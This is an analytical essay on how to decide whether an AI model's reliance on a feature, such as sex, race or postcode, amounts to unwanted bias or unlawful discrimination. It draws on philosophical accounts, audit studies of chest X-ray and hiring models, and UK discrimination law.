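# Deciding when a feature or correlation learned by an AI model counts as unwanted bias

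## Why reliance on a feature does not by itself show discrimination

AI models learn patterns from past data and use them to score loan applicants, rank job applications, estimate the risk of disease and generate text. Many of these patterns correlate with sex, race, age or disability, so a model that learns them will often treat people differently on those grounds. Engineers can measure this, for example by changing an applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the score changes. Such a difference is *unwanted bias* only if it violates some stated moral, legal or task standard, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether the bias is unwanted.

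### Features, correlations and proxies

A *feature* is a piece of information that can affect a model's output. Some features are input variables, such as the income and postcode on a loan form. Others are patterns that form inside a model during training. For example, a language model may contain a pattern that becomes active when the text is about a woman. A model *relies* on a feature if changing the feature would change the model's output.

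Models learn to rely on features because of correlations. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) uses "correlation" broadly, for any observed tendency of one variable to change along with another. Sometimes one variable causes the other, as drought causes poor harvests. Sometimes the correlation is due to chance, or a third variable affects both. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon, so a person could predict the tides fairly well from moonlight. Ordinary training rewards accurate prediction, and an indirect correlation like this can be as useful for prediction as a causal one.

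A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The list varies by law: the UK's Equality Act 2010 names nine, including age, disability, race and sex, while the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes language, property and political opinion. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of list as an open social decision that developers cannot settle by technical means. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* offers a reason for giving race and gender special attention: whole societies have historically organised themselves around both, shutting the same people out of work, education, credit and housing at once.

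Other features can still carry the information in a protected attribute after it is removed from the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a lender whose model never receives the borrower's race but learns that ZIP code predicts repayment. Because of housing segregation, ZIP code also correlates with race, and the model may reject about as many Black borrowers as it would if race were included. ZIP code is a *proxy* here, meaning a feature that is associated with a protected attribute and affects the output.

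That definition is deliberately thin and implies no criticism. Philosophers and lawyers often want the word to mean more, and the encyclopedia entry compares four accounts. A trait might be a proxy because it correlates strongly with the protected attribute, because it predicts the outcome *only* through that correlation, because past injustice produced the correlation, or because somebody chose the trait in order to select by race or sex. ZIP code is not a proxy for race on the second account, since it also tracks income and wealth, but it is on the third. So whether a model uses a proxy for race may depend on which definition has been chosen.

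### The missing premise

An accusation of discrimination against a model has three steps, though people often leave the middle one unspoken:

1. The model relies on feature F in this decision.
2. Relying on F in this decision is wrong, or unlawful.
3. Therefore the model discriminates.

Tests can show that a model relies on a feature, but not that the reliance is discriminatory, because a measured change in output doesn't show whether the change should have occurred. Other facts are relevant, such as how accurate the model is, whom it disadvantages, and whether the employer had another way of choosing. But each of those facts counts for or against the model only under some standard, which has to come from moral argument or law. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) likewise treats a statistical disparity as a possible reason to consider whether discrimination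 has arisen, which still depends on the legal tests.

Suppose a tester examines two models, one that estimates a patient's risk of prostate cancer and one that screens applications for software engineering jobs. For each model, the tester changes the recorded sex from male to female, leaves the rest of the record alone, and finds that the score falls. Both models therefore rely on recorded sex. Few people would want the cancer model changed, but most would want the screening model withdrawn.

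It is tempting to put the difference down to accuracy, as if sex were informative about prostates and uninformative about engineers. That won't do. In a firm whose managers have long undervalued their female engineers, sex may predict quite well who gets promoted, and a model that learns this correlation is accurate about the firm. The objection to it survives. What separates the two cases is a judgement about reasons: having a prostate is a good reason for a higher estimate of prostate cancer risk, and being a man is no reason for an interview. (Recorded sex is itself only a stand-in for having a prostate. A transgender woman whose record reads "female" may well have one, and a model that went by the record alone would underrate her risk.)

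*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives several pairs of cases that share a statistical pattern but receive opposite verdicts. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which can be used to measure how strongly a model associates one word with another. If "male" is more strongly associated with "prostate" than "female" is, Waters and Honenberger call the bias acceptable and recommend no action. If "male" is more strongly associated with "doctor", they call the bias unacceptable and suggest retraining or corrective human feedback. They also accept a higher false positive rate for men than for women in a prostate cancer model, but not a higher rate for African Americans than for white Americans in a model that predicts criminal reoffending. Only a view about what is unfair can explain why the verdicts differ within each pair.

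Part of the confusion comes from the word "discriminates". In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Discrimination*, Sangiuliano starts from a generic definition, that a thing is discriminatory if it disadvantages a victim because of some trait the victim has. This definition doesn't mention wrongness, so it makes sense to speak of permissible discrimination. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) makes the same distinction. It counts different treatment as discrimination in a non-normative sense when a perceived difference explains the treatment, and it treats the conditions under which discrimination is wrong as a separate question.

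In this thin sense, a test that found both reliance and a disadvantage would be enough to establish line 3 without line 2. But hardly anyone who reads that a hiring model discriminates takes the word in the thin sense. Sangiuliano observes that the label usually works as an allegation, or at least a presumption, of wrongdoing. A critic who proves only the thin claim but lets readers take it as an accusation has left out line 2.

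Some philosophers have tried to build a presumption of wrongness explicitly into the definition of discrimination. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose view Sangiuliano discusses, adds the condition that the act belongs to a widespread pattern of such acts, and that this makes it harmful or disrespectful. Meeting the fuller definition is then "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". Benjamin Eidelson prefers to define discrimination separately from judging whether it is wrong, because he thinks a definition adjusted to fit our moral intuitions relies on them without examining them. Eidelson's approach looks safer for anyone auditing a model, because the auditor can report that the model relies on a feature, and the people who must justify or condemn that reliance have to give their reasons.

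### Neutral and evaluative senses of "bias"

"Bias" is ambiguous in the same way. Fazelpour and Danks's *Algorithmic bias* (2021) defines it, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact relative to some norm, so the same model can be biased relative to one norm and unbiased relative to another. Its running example is a university that uses records of former students to predict the success of new ones. The model is statistically biased if its predictions depart systematically from the past record and morally biased if they depend in illegitimate ways on a student's gender, and neither implies the other.

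Suppose a university measures student success by first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. A model that predicts those grades without statistical bias could still count against minority applicants for admission or financial aid, and more heavily than a model built on second-year grades. If the university used the same model to decide who gets extra support, it might benefit those students. Fazelpour and Danks conclude that bias depends on the domain and the purpose as well as on the mathematics, so the same algorithm may be biased at one university but not at another.

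Waters and Honenberger think that defining bias as "deviation from a norm" is too broad, because any crime or failed athletic try-out would then count as a bias. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define it as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context, meaning that something comes out unequal where one might have expected it to come out equal. A coin can be biased in this sense without anything being morally wrong. The definition also implies that a useful model must be biased in some way, since a perfectly symmetrical one could not represent the fact that men get prostate cancer and women do not.

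Other sources include a negative judgment in the definition of bias. Google's glossary of fairness terms defines it as "stereotyping, prejudice or favoritism towards some things, people, or groups over others". Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, combines the two senses, defining the term as performance or outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate "or otherwise disparate". The last phrase would cover the prostate cancer model, though the words before it suggest that something has gone wrong. An engineer who reports that a model "shows bias by sex" may mean only that its outputs differ by sex, but a journalist or a judge may reasonably take this to mean that the model is unfair.

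If "bias" means only asymmetry, we need a way to identify the asymmetries worth correcting. Waters and Honenberger argue that an unacceptable bias is almost always unacceptable for at least one of three reasons. It may make the system misrepresent something, as an unrepresentative sample does. It may distribute resources unfairly among people, where resources include attention and how a group is portrayed. Or it may violate an ideal the process was supposed to follow, such as the rules of probability or an organisation's own stated procedure.

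A single bias can be wrong in more than one way. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity that has promised to rank emergency applications by severity of need and then by distance from its stores. If staff instead put applications from certain places last whatever the need, they break the charity's own procedure and probably a principle of equal treatment too. Distinguishing these wrongs still matters because they have different remedies. Given data in which African Americans reoffend at a higher rate, Waters and Honenberger would first check whether the sample is skewed, then whether the records contain errors. A better sample or more accurate records would fix those problems. If the data pass both checks, the inequality is real, and the remaining questions are whether it is unfair and whether decisions based on the model would perpetuate it.

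This order of work is helpful, but it does not supply the second premise. "Unfair" is one of the three reasons, but the classification includes no theory of unfairness. Waters and Honenberger offer guidance on what evidence to look for and what kind of argument to make, and they acknowledge that this is not a one-step criterion.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

Machine-learning researchers often express disapproval of a correlation by calling it *spurious*, a more technical-sounding word that in statistics means the correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang studied how the word is used in practice by searching for papers on spurious correlations and "shortcuts" and coding 287 of them by the reasons given for objecting. Only 12 papers, about 4%, relied on a causal definition. The papers usually objected on four other grounds, and the counts for these overlap because a paper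 could give more than one.

| Ground | Correlations a model should use | Papers | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Those that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) | Which future data matter |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | What exactly the task is |
| Human-likeness | Those a human would use for the task | 53 (18%) | How humans do it, and which humans |
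| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) | Which harms count |

The four grounds often agree, and then nobody has to choose one in order to reject a model. Bell and Wang describe a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to rely on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because both the token's position and the rate of disease differed between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, relying on it would fail at a fourth hospital, no doctor would diagnose that way, and patients could suffer from the errors.

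Each ground still depends on a choice that the data do not determine. Whether a feature is relevant, for example, depends on the task. Researchers who classify images commonly assume that the object matters and the background does not, so they fault a model that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Bell and Wang challenge this assumption with a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The photograph is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and shows an angler posing with the catch. Only the fish is relevant if "tench" is the one permitted answer, but the angler is also relevant if the task is to understand the photograph.

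Whether a correlation generalises depends on the range of data in which it has to hold. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so requiring this would make all correlations spurious. Researchers rarely specify the range they have in mind, even though a correlation may hold in photographs from another city and fail in photographs from another continent.

Judging a model by whether it uses the same features as people assumes a settled account of how people do the task. Critics fault image classifiers for relying on texture where people rely on shape, but psychologists have found that some results on visual perception, drawn mostly from Western, educated participants, differ substantially in other societies. Developers also don't always want a model to imitate people. They often want medical systems to outperform doctors, for example, and a system that used only the cues doctors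 use might never do so.

Of the reasons researchers give for objecting to a correlation, harm comes closest to being openly moral, but they apply it unevenly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, women make up 95% of the people with blond hair, so models that classify hair colour tend to use gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that it causes much harm. A correlation can also be true and stable and still cause harm. Minority groups attract a disproportionate share of online abuse, so words like "gay" or "lesbian" reliably correlate with abusive text, but a moderation filter that uses this correlation will remove innocent posts by and about the people it should protect.

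The four grounds can lead to different conclusions about an ordinary correlation, such as the one between gendered wording and nursing in biographies. Researchers have studied the removal of gender information from language models using a task in which a model reads a short professional biography and names the person's occupation. Most nurses are women, so "she" and "her" appear often in nurses' biographies, and a model can learn to treat these words as evidence for "nurse". The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition because the pronoun does not make anyone a nurse. A person's sex influences both the pronoun and, through upbringing, expectations and hiring, the occupation.

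The correlation also looks spurious when judged by relevance, if the task is to recognise the work a biography describes. Nursing consists of caring for patients, and the pronoun describes none of that. But the pronoun is a good clue if the task is to guess an occupation from anything in the text.

The model's use of pronouns to identify nurses may be acceptable if the criterion is generalisability. Bell and Wang note that most nurses worldwide are women, so the correlation will probably hold in next year's biographies and in those from most other countries. It fails on a test set with equal numbers of male and female nurses, but someone has to decide that the model should be judged on that test set.

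The model probably also does well if we judge it by how human-like it is, which is an uncomfortable result. A person who reads a vague biography ("she works long shifts at the city hospital") may well think of a nurse sooner than a surgeon, for the same reason the model does, but an experienced recruiter who knew the stereotype and guarded against it would not. The standard of human-likeness doesn't specify which of these readers the model should resemble.

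Whether the correlation causes harm depends on how the labels are used. If a recruitment site uses them to decide who sees which vacancies, female surgeons may be shown advertisements for nursing posts and male nurses may miss them. If a historian uses the same labels for a rough count of occupations in an archive, they do little harm beyond miscounting some of the people who defied the pattern. For the recruitment site, the correlation is therefore unacceptable on relevance and harm, but probably acceptable on generalisability and likeness to an ordinary reader. These verdicts differ even though nobody disputes that the model relies on the pronoun. A developer who calls the correlation "spurious" and removes it has chosen among them without saying so.

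### The rule against ever using a protected attribute

Even for sex and race, a model's reliance on the feature shows discrimination only with a second premise about when such reliance is wrong. That premise could be that deciding about a person by a protected attribute is always wrong. If that is true, reliance on sex or race is enough to show discrimination without further weighing, but the premise needs defending like any other.

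People can agree about how a model uses race and still disagree about whether that use is discriminatory, because they hold different views of fairness. *Formal equality* is the view that fairness means treating people alike whatever their group. *Substantive equality* is the view that fairness may require different treatment to correct unequal starting points, so its defenders could accept a use of race that defenders of formal equality would forbid. The legal principle nearest to formal equality is anticlassification, which holds that government should stop classifying people by race or gender. Antisubordination, which holds that the law should protect the disadvantaged, is closer to substantive equality. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) describes a sharp turn in American law from antisubordination towards anticlassification.

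Technical researchers often adopt the strict rule without arguing for it. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that fairness researchers tend to equate disparate treatment, the American term for direct discrimination, with using protected variables, and describes this as a simplification of the law.

Taken literally, the rule prohibits the prostate cancer model. It also prohibits a theatre from advertising for a man to play a male role, an example that Regoli and colleagues repeat from earlier work. They also point out that the UK's Equality Act permits direct age discrimination where there is an objective justification. A defender of the rule can add exceptions for medicine, acting and age, but a rule that allows exceptions for good enough reasons requires the weighing that the original rule was meant to avoid.

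Proxies cause a second difficulty. If the rule covers only the attribute itself, the lender in the earlier example complies while still turning away much the same borrowers. If it covers everything that correlates with race, the lender may have to stop using income as well. The defender has to decide which proxies to forbid, and that decision depends on which of the four rival accounts of a proxy they accept.

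Perhaps the best defence of a flat prohibition doesn't depend on every use of a feature being wrong in itself. Sangiuliano reports the philosopher Richard Arneson's argument that discrimination may be wrong because it breaks a social rule worth having, even when the particular act does no harm. People who decide case by case whether they may discriminate will sometimes decide badly, so a flat prohibition, though too broad, may prevent more harm than it causes. The argument is plausible for hiring, where employers have long found reasons to prefer men and usually lose little by ignoring sex. It is much weaker for cancer screening, where ignoring sex would mean needless tests for people who have no prostate or worse estimates for those who do.

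## Establishing what the model relies on

Nobody can enforce a rule about a model's use of sex or race without first finding out whether the model uses them. This is fairly easy when each input sits in a labelled column. It is much harder when the input is an X-ray or a CV, because race has no column and the model may still infer it. Investigators usually specify the decision they are examining, change one cue in the input, estimate how much each feature contributes, look for the attribute inside the model, and finally try removing it. Each of these steps establishes less than people tend to assume.

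### Fixing the decision and the output

A hiring model may rate each applicant, rank them or reject everyone below a cut-off, and race can affect one of these outputs without affecting the others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. The choice between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the demographic cues did.

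The choice of measure matters in medicine too. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on two public American collections of X-rays. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In one collection, the AUC for "no finding", meaning a clear X-ray, was 0.85 for both Black and White patients. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden a difference in errors. With a single cut-off for everyone, the model wrongly cleared 25% of the abnormal scans from Black patients and 19% of those from White patients.

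The investigator also has to specify the population. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Whether the feature can stand in for the attribute depends on where the firm uses the model.

### Changing one cue at a time

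The most direct test is to give the model two inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs. The method comes from labour economics. As *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent out fictitious CVs under racially suggestive names and found substantially different callback rates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts this design to language models. It uses 6,006 real job postings with four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 Black–White pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender but different names. Since only the names differ within a pair, a systematic difference in the scores must come from the names.

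The difference may come from something other than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that four models identified the intended race of every name on its list. But one of them also rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, another rated none of them that way, and no model rated a White-coded name as lower status. A low score for a Black-coded name might therefore be a response to race, to class or to an unfamiliar name. Separating race from status would require an experiment that holds perceived status fixed. Names can also signal age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found that six models favoured older and more popular names, and that the preference depended heavily on the sentence around the name.

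An investigator can detect this problem by trying several cues for the same group. Tonneau and colleagues did so with 14.8 million prompts, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, and the apparent bias changed in size and even in direction with the cue. The remedy is to vary the bundled cues independently. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) crossed the prestige of an institution with country of origin, giving four combinations. Prestige raised the average score by 0.185 (95% interval 0.093 to 0.275) and country by 0.126 (0.037 to 0.218). A test that changed both at once would have run the two effects together. (College affiliations can also signal race, as in a hiring experiment described in a later section.)

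Changing one cue can also produce a person who is very unlikely to exist. If a tester changes "male" to "female" in the record of a patient with prostate cancer, the model may respond to the contradiction and not to the patient's sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* started with 330 published radiology cases, excluded those involving diseases much more common in one sex, such as breast, gynaecological and andrological diseases, and rewrote each remaining case in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. The exclusions avoid such contradictions, but the results then don't cover the diseases for which sex matters most. Without such exclusions, a tester should be suspicious if the largest changes in the model's output occur mostly in records whose details no longer fit together.

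Even a realistic pair can mislead if the attribute affects the model's score through another input. Suppose a hiring model uses only years of continuous employment, and women in the data have fewer because they took leave to care for children. Changing only the recorded sex will not change the score, although the model scores women lower on average. Tschantz distinguishes this kind of test, which holds the other inputs fixed, from one that lets them change along with the attribute. Which test is appropriate depends on which causal paths from sex to the decision the investigator wants to count.

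### Sharing credit among features

For a model with hundreds of inputs, investigators often use *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. The shares become unreliable when inputs are correlated. Tschantz gives the extreme case of two features that carry identical information. Ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small, gives either feature a weight of 1 when it is the only one of the two included, but 0.5 when both are. Lasso regression, which tends to drop features, may give one of them no weight, and which one can be down to chance.

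If postcode and income carried almost the same information in a lender's data, three audits could report that postcode had full weight, half weight or no weight in models that make practically the same predictions. The warning sign is that weight shifts between the features when the investigator retrains the model on a fresh sample, or that one feature's weight jumps when the investigator removes the other. In such cases, reporting the combined contribution of the whole group of features is safer.

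The results also depend on how the investigator removes a feature. Tschantz notes that deleting the value, marking it as missing and replacing it with the average may give different answers.

For images, attribution usually produces a map of the pixels that most affected the output. Such a map would work well for finding the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays, because the token is in one corner. It is much less useful for information spread across the whole image, such as race in medical scans.

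### Reading race from medical scans

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that could predict it, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. None of the obvious explanations they tested was sufficient. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model given age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. When the researchers covered the regions highlighted by the attribution maps, the networks still predicted race better than chance. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it.

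These experiments show that the scans contain information about race. To test whether a diagnostic model's internal features also contain it, researchers use a *probe*, a small model trained to predict an attribute from those features. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network trained to detect disease, removed its final layer, froze the rest and trained a new final layer to predict race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.86. The published paper says that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance". Its authors worry that a model could use race to misdiagnose Black patients and that radiologists would have no way of noticing.

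The probe result alone is not enough to conclude that diagnostic models use race. Glocker and colleagues tested that inference by running the same kind of probe on networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosis.

| Network under the probe | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
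| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe trained to predict race did about as well using features from a network that had never seen an X-ray as it did using features from the diagnostic network. Because the probe is itself trained, it can learn to detect race by combining general features for shape and texture. The layer that makes the diagnosis has its own weights for those features and may combine them in a way that has nothing to do with race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute.

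They also examined the diagnoses. When they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in age and rate of disease, most of the difference in false positives for "no finding" disappeared. A difference remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In one collection, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race to make these diagnoses, but warn that their methods could miss a weak link.

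### Removing the information

Changing a model's encoding tests more directly whether the model uses what it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with six models and 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They subtracted the part of each model's internal features that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, then retrained the diagnostic classifier and measured how much AUC fell across ten findings.

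Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the features, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's performance by less than 0.001. Race had an average AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict than either, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered performance the most, by 0.018. The size of the drop depended much less on how clearly the models encoded an attribute than on how strongly the attribute correlated with the findings in the hospital's records.

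The figure for race doesn't prove that the models ignore it, for two reasons. First, the subtraction was linear, and a more flexible probe could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear method, sex and race again came last, with a small effect remaining. Second, they retrained the classifier after each removal. A small loss therefore shows that a classifier can manage without the linear signal for race, perhaps by using a correlated feature, but the original classifier may still have used that signal. Tschantz draws the same distinction, arguing that an experimenter who wants to learn what a finished model uses should leave it unchanged, because retraining tests the learning procedure.

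In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of the same model to encode an attribute more or less strongly, and checked whether error rates became more unequal as the encoding grew stronger. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), inequality between Black and White patients rose with the encoding of race (rank correlation 0.469). A skin-disease model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on this difference.

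Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, likewise found that models that encoded demographics more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of up to 0.82. They conclude that medical models use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model can encode demographics without using them. Their evidence that models use this information is weaker than Brown and colleagues', because they compared models trained with different settings, and a setting might increase both the encoding and the gap.

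These results seem to conflict with the tiny drop in performance that Kim and colleagues found when they removed race, but the studies measured different outputs. A model's use of race could shift errors from one group to another at a given cut-off while hardly affecting overall accuracy. Work on age fits this explanation. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased sex, race and age from chest X-ray features and found smaller differences between age groups in how often the models labelled sick patients healthy. Kim and colleagues removed age along with two heart conditions and found no systematic change in the AUC gaps between age groups. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that some diagnostic models depend on race for some conditions, so an investigator has to test the model and condition at hand.

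A gap in performance between groups is not evidence that the model relies on group membership either. In the Boston data, the average difference in AUC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values was 0.069, and removing race linearly barely changed it. Kim and colleagues think the gap reflects differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear, and noise in the smaller groups.

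If removing an attribute lowers a model's accuracy, the loss can have more than one explanation. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) uses the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age and, like ageing, changes the optic disc. A classifier may lose accuracy without age information because it had been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a shortcut. It may also lose accuracy because the signs of glaucoma resemble the signs of age, so removing the signs of age also removes some of the signs of glaucoma. Sharma calls this an overlap.

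To tell a shortcut from an overlap, Sharma pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, then repeats the removal. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in these pairs, so the removal should hurt performance only if there is an overlap. As a control, Sharma also removes directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes. In chest X-rays with cardiomegaly, a small loss in performance remained after matching on age and disappeared only after matching on sex as well, so someone who matched on age alone would have mistaken the model's use of sex for biology.

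Sharma calls a shortcut "a fairness problem" because a healthy older patient may get a false alarm. But the test shows only that the classifier uses a link between age and diagnosis in the sample. Age is a real risk factor for glaucoma, so whether the classifier should use that link is a separate question. Brown and colleagues include a judgement in their definition of a shortcut. They count an effect as a shortcut if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance, and the user decides how much improvement is considerable.

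### Defining proxy use

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, offer a precise test for whether a model uses a proxy. Their models add up weighted inputs:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

A *component* of the model keeps some fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

A component's *association* is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its *influence* is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. A model exhibits proxy use if at least one component reaches a chosen threshold on both measures. For example, a component that correlates with race but barely affects the output does not count.

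Examining combinations of inputs reveals proxies that examining each input alone would miss. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in American communities from 90 variables. The single variable most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions.

They also let the user declare one variable acceptable. A proxy is then exempt if it stops being a proxy once that variable's contribution is removed, and if its association with the protected attribute is not much greater than the variable's own. They tried this on an approximation of a Chicago police model that scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. When they declared gang membership acceptable, no remaining proxy had an association with race of 0.033 or more.

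The exemption doesn't change anyone's score. Yeom and colleagues chose gang membership because it is a plausible cause of involvement in violence, and the algorithm does not check that choice. For the community crime model, they report that "a cursory analysis" suggested the variables were not justifiable correlates of race, but they don't state the standard they used.

Tschantz doubts that any such definition of a proxy is the right one. Several elements recur in earlier definitions, but Tschantz finds no canonical set of them. Some definitions require only that a feature can predict the protected attribute. Others also require that the model uses the feature, that it does so *because* the feature predicts the attribute, or that the decisions end up unequal. Yeom and colleagues require prediction and use. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele could meet both requirements in a model that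 predicts sickle-cell anaemia, since the allele is more common in some racial groups, but Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race. Yeom and colleagues could exempt the test, but only if someone first judged it a legitimate basis for the prediction.

Tschantz expects any exact definition of "proxy" either to be artificially narrow or to rule out almost all classification. That seems a good reason not to treat the label as a finding. An investigator can still measure and report a component's association and influence without settling what "proxy" means.

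### Writing the finding down

Results from small groups often give false reassurance. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a model that reads pathology reports. When its developers removed the features it shared with a model that predicts race, accuracy in the three largest racial groups changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The results varied more in smaller groups, and the developers limit their reassurance to the majority population. The usual sign of this problem is a wide interval. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Arabic names scored 0.094 higher than Anglo names, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.204. That interval is compatible with no difference, but also with a difference larger than the estimated effect of prestige.

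Running many comparisons creates the opposite danger, because some will look significant by chance. In 36 tests at the usual 5% level, about two will do so on average even if the model ignores every cue. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

A usable finding therefore specifies the data, the change, the output, and the size and uncertainty of the effect, without words like "shortcut" or "biased". For example, one of Sharma's results for the image model DINOv2 could be written this way: In the PAPILA collection of 420 eyes, removing age and sex from DINOv2's features and retraining the glaucoma classifier lowered its AUC by 0.090 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.133). Among 79 pairs of eyes matched by age, too few to match by sex as well, there was no detectable loss.

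## Applying discrimination law to the feature

A model's reliance on a feature matters in law only if the decision falls within a discrimination statute. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* gives the example of a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Many people would find this unfair, because the price of a phone is weak evidence of whether its owner repays loans. UK law doesn't prohibit it in itself, since income, poverty and spending habits are not protected attributes. If Android users came disproportionately from one ethnic group, a claimant could still try to argue indirect discrimination, which is described below. The statutes also bind only certain parties, chiefly employers, landlords, public bodies and providers of goods and services.

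Where a statute applies, a claimant can allege direct or indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination*, called disparate treatment in American law, is worse treatment because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, is a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Each claim involves several tests, and measuring how much the model relies on the feature usually helps with only one or two of them.

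### Direct discrimination

In the UK, a claimant has to show that the defendant treated them less favourably than someone without the attribute, and that the attribute was the reason. The closest technical test is to change one cue at a time, because courts ask whether the claimant would have received the same decision but for the attribute. An experiment with invented CVs is not enough, because the claimant also needs evidence that the employer used the score and that a comparable person of the other sex would have been treated better. Re-scoring the claimant's own application with only the sex changed would be more persuasive than an average over thousands of fictional applicants.

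A decision-maker can also rely on a protected attribute without treating anyone less favourably. For example, when a clinic uses a patient's sex to choose the right reference range for a blood test, every patient gets a more accurate result. UK law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected attribute.

A good motive is no defence to direct discrimination. JFS, an oversubscribed Jewish school in London, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, and recognition usually depended on the mother's descent. In 2009 a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that this was direct race discrimination, even though the school's motives were religious. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* quotes Lady Hale's conclusion that "the law admits of no defence". Outside the exceptions Parliament has made, including one for age,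 a defendant cannot argue that the discrimination was worthwhile.

Deleting the sex column doesn't guarantee compliance either. UK and EU courts treat a criterion as the protected attribute itself when the two correspond exactly. They have treated pregnancy as equivalent to sex, and likewise a statutory retirement age that differed for men and women. Postcode does not correspond exactly to race, so a claim about it would normally be for indirect discrimination. A pattern inside a neural network that separates men's CVs from women's almost perfectly is harder to classify. A claimant could argue that using it amounts to using sex itself, and the employer could reply that it is only strongly correlated with sex. As of 2025, there was no reported UK judgment on a comparable automated decision.

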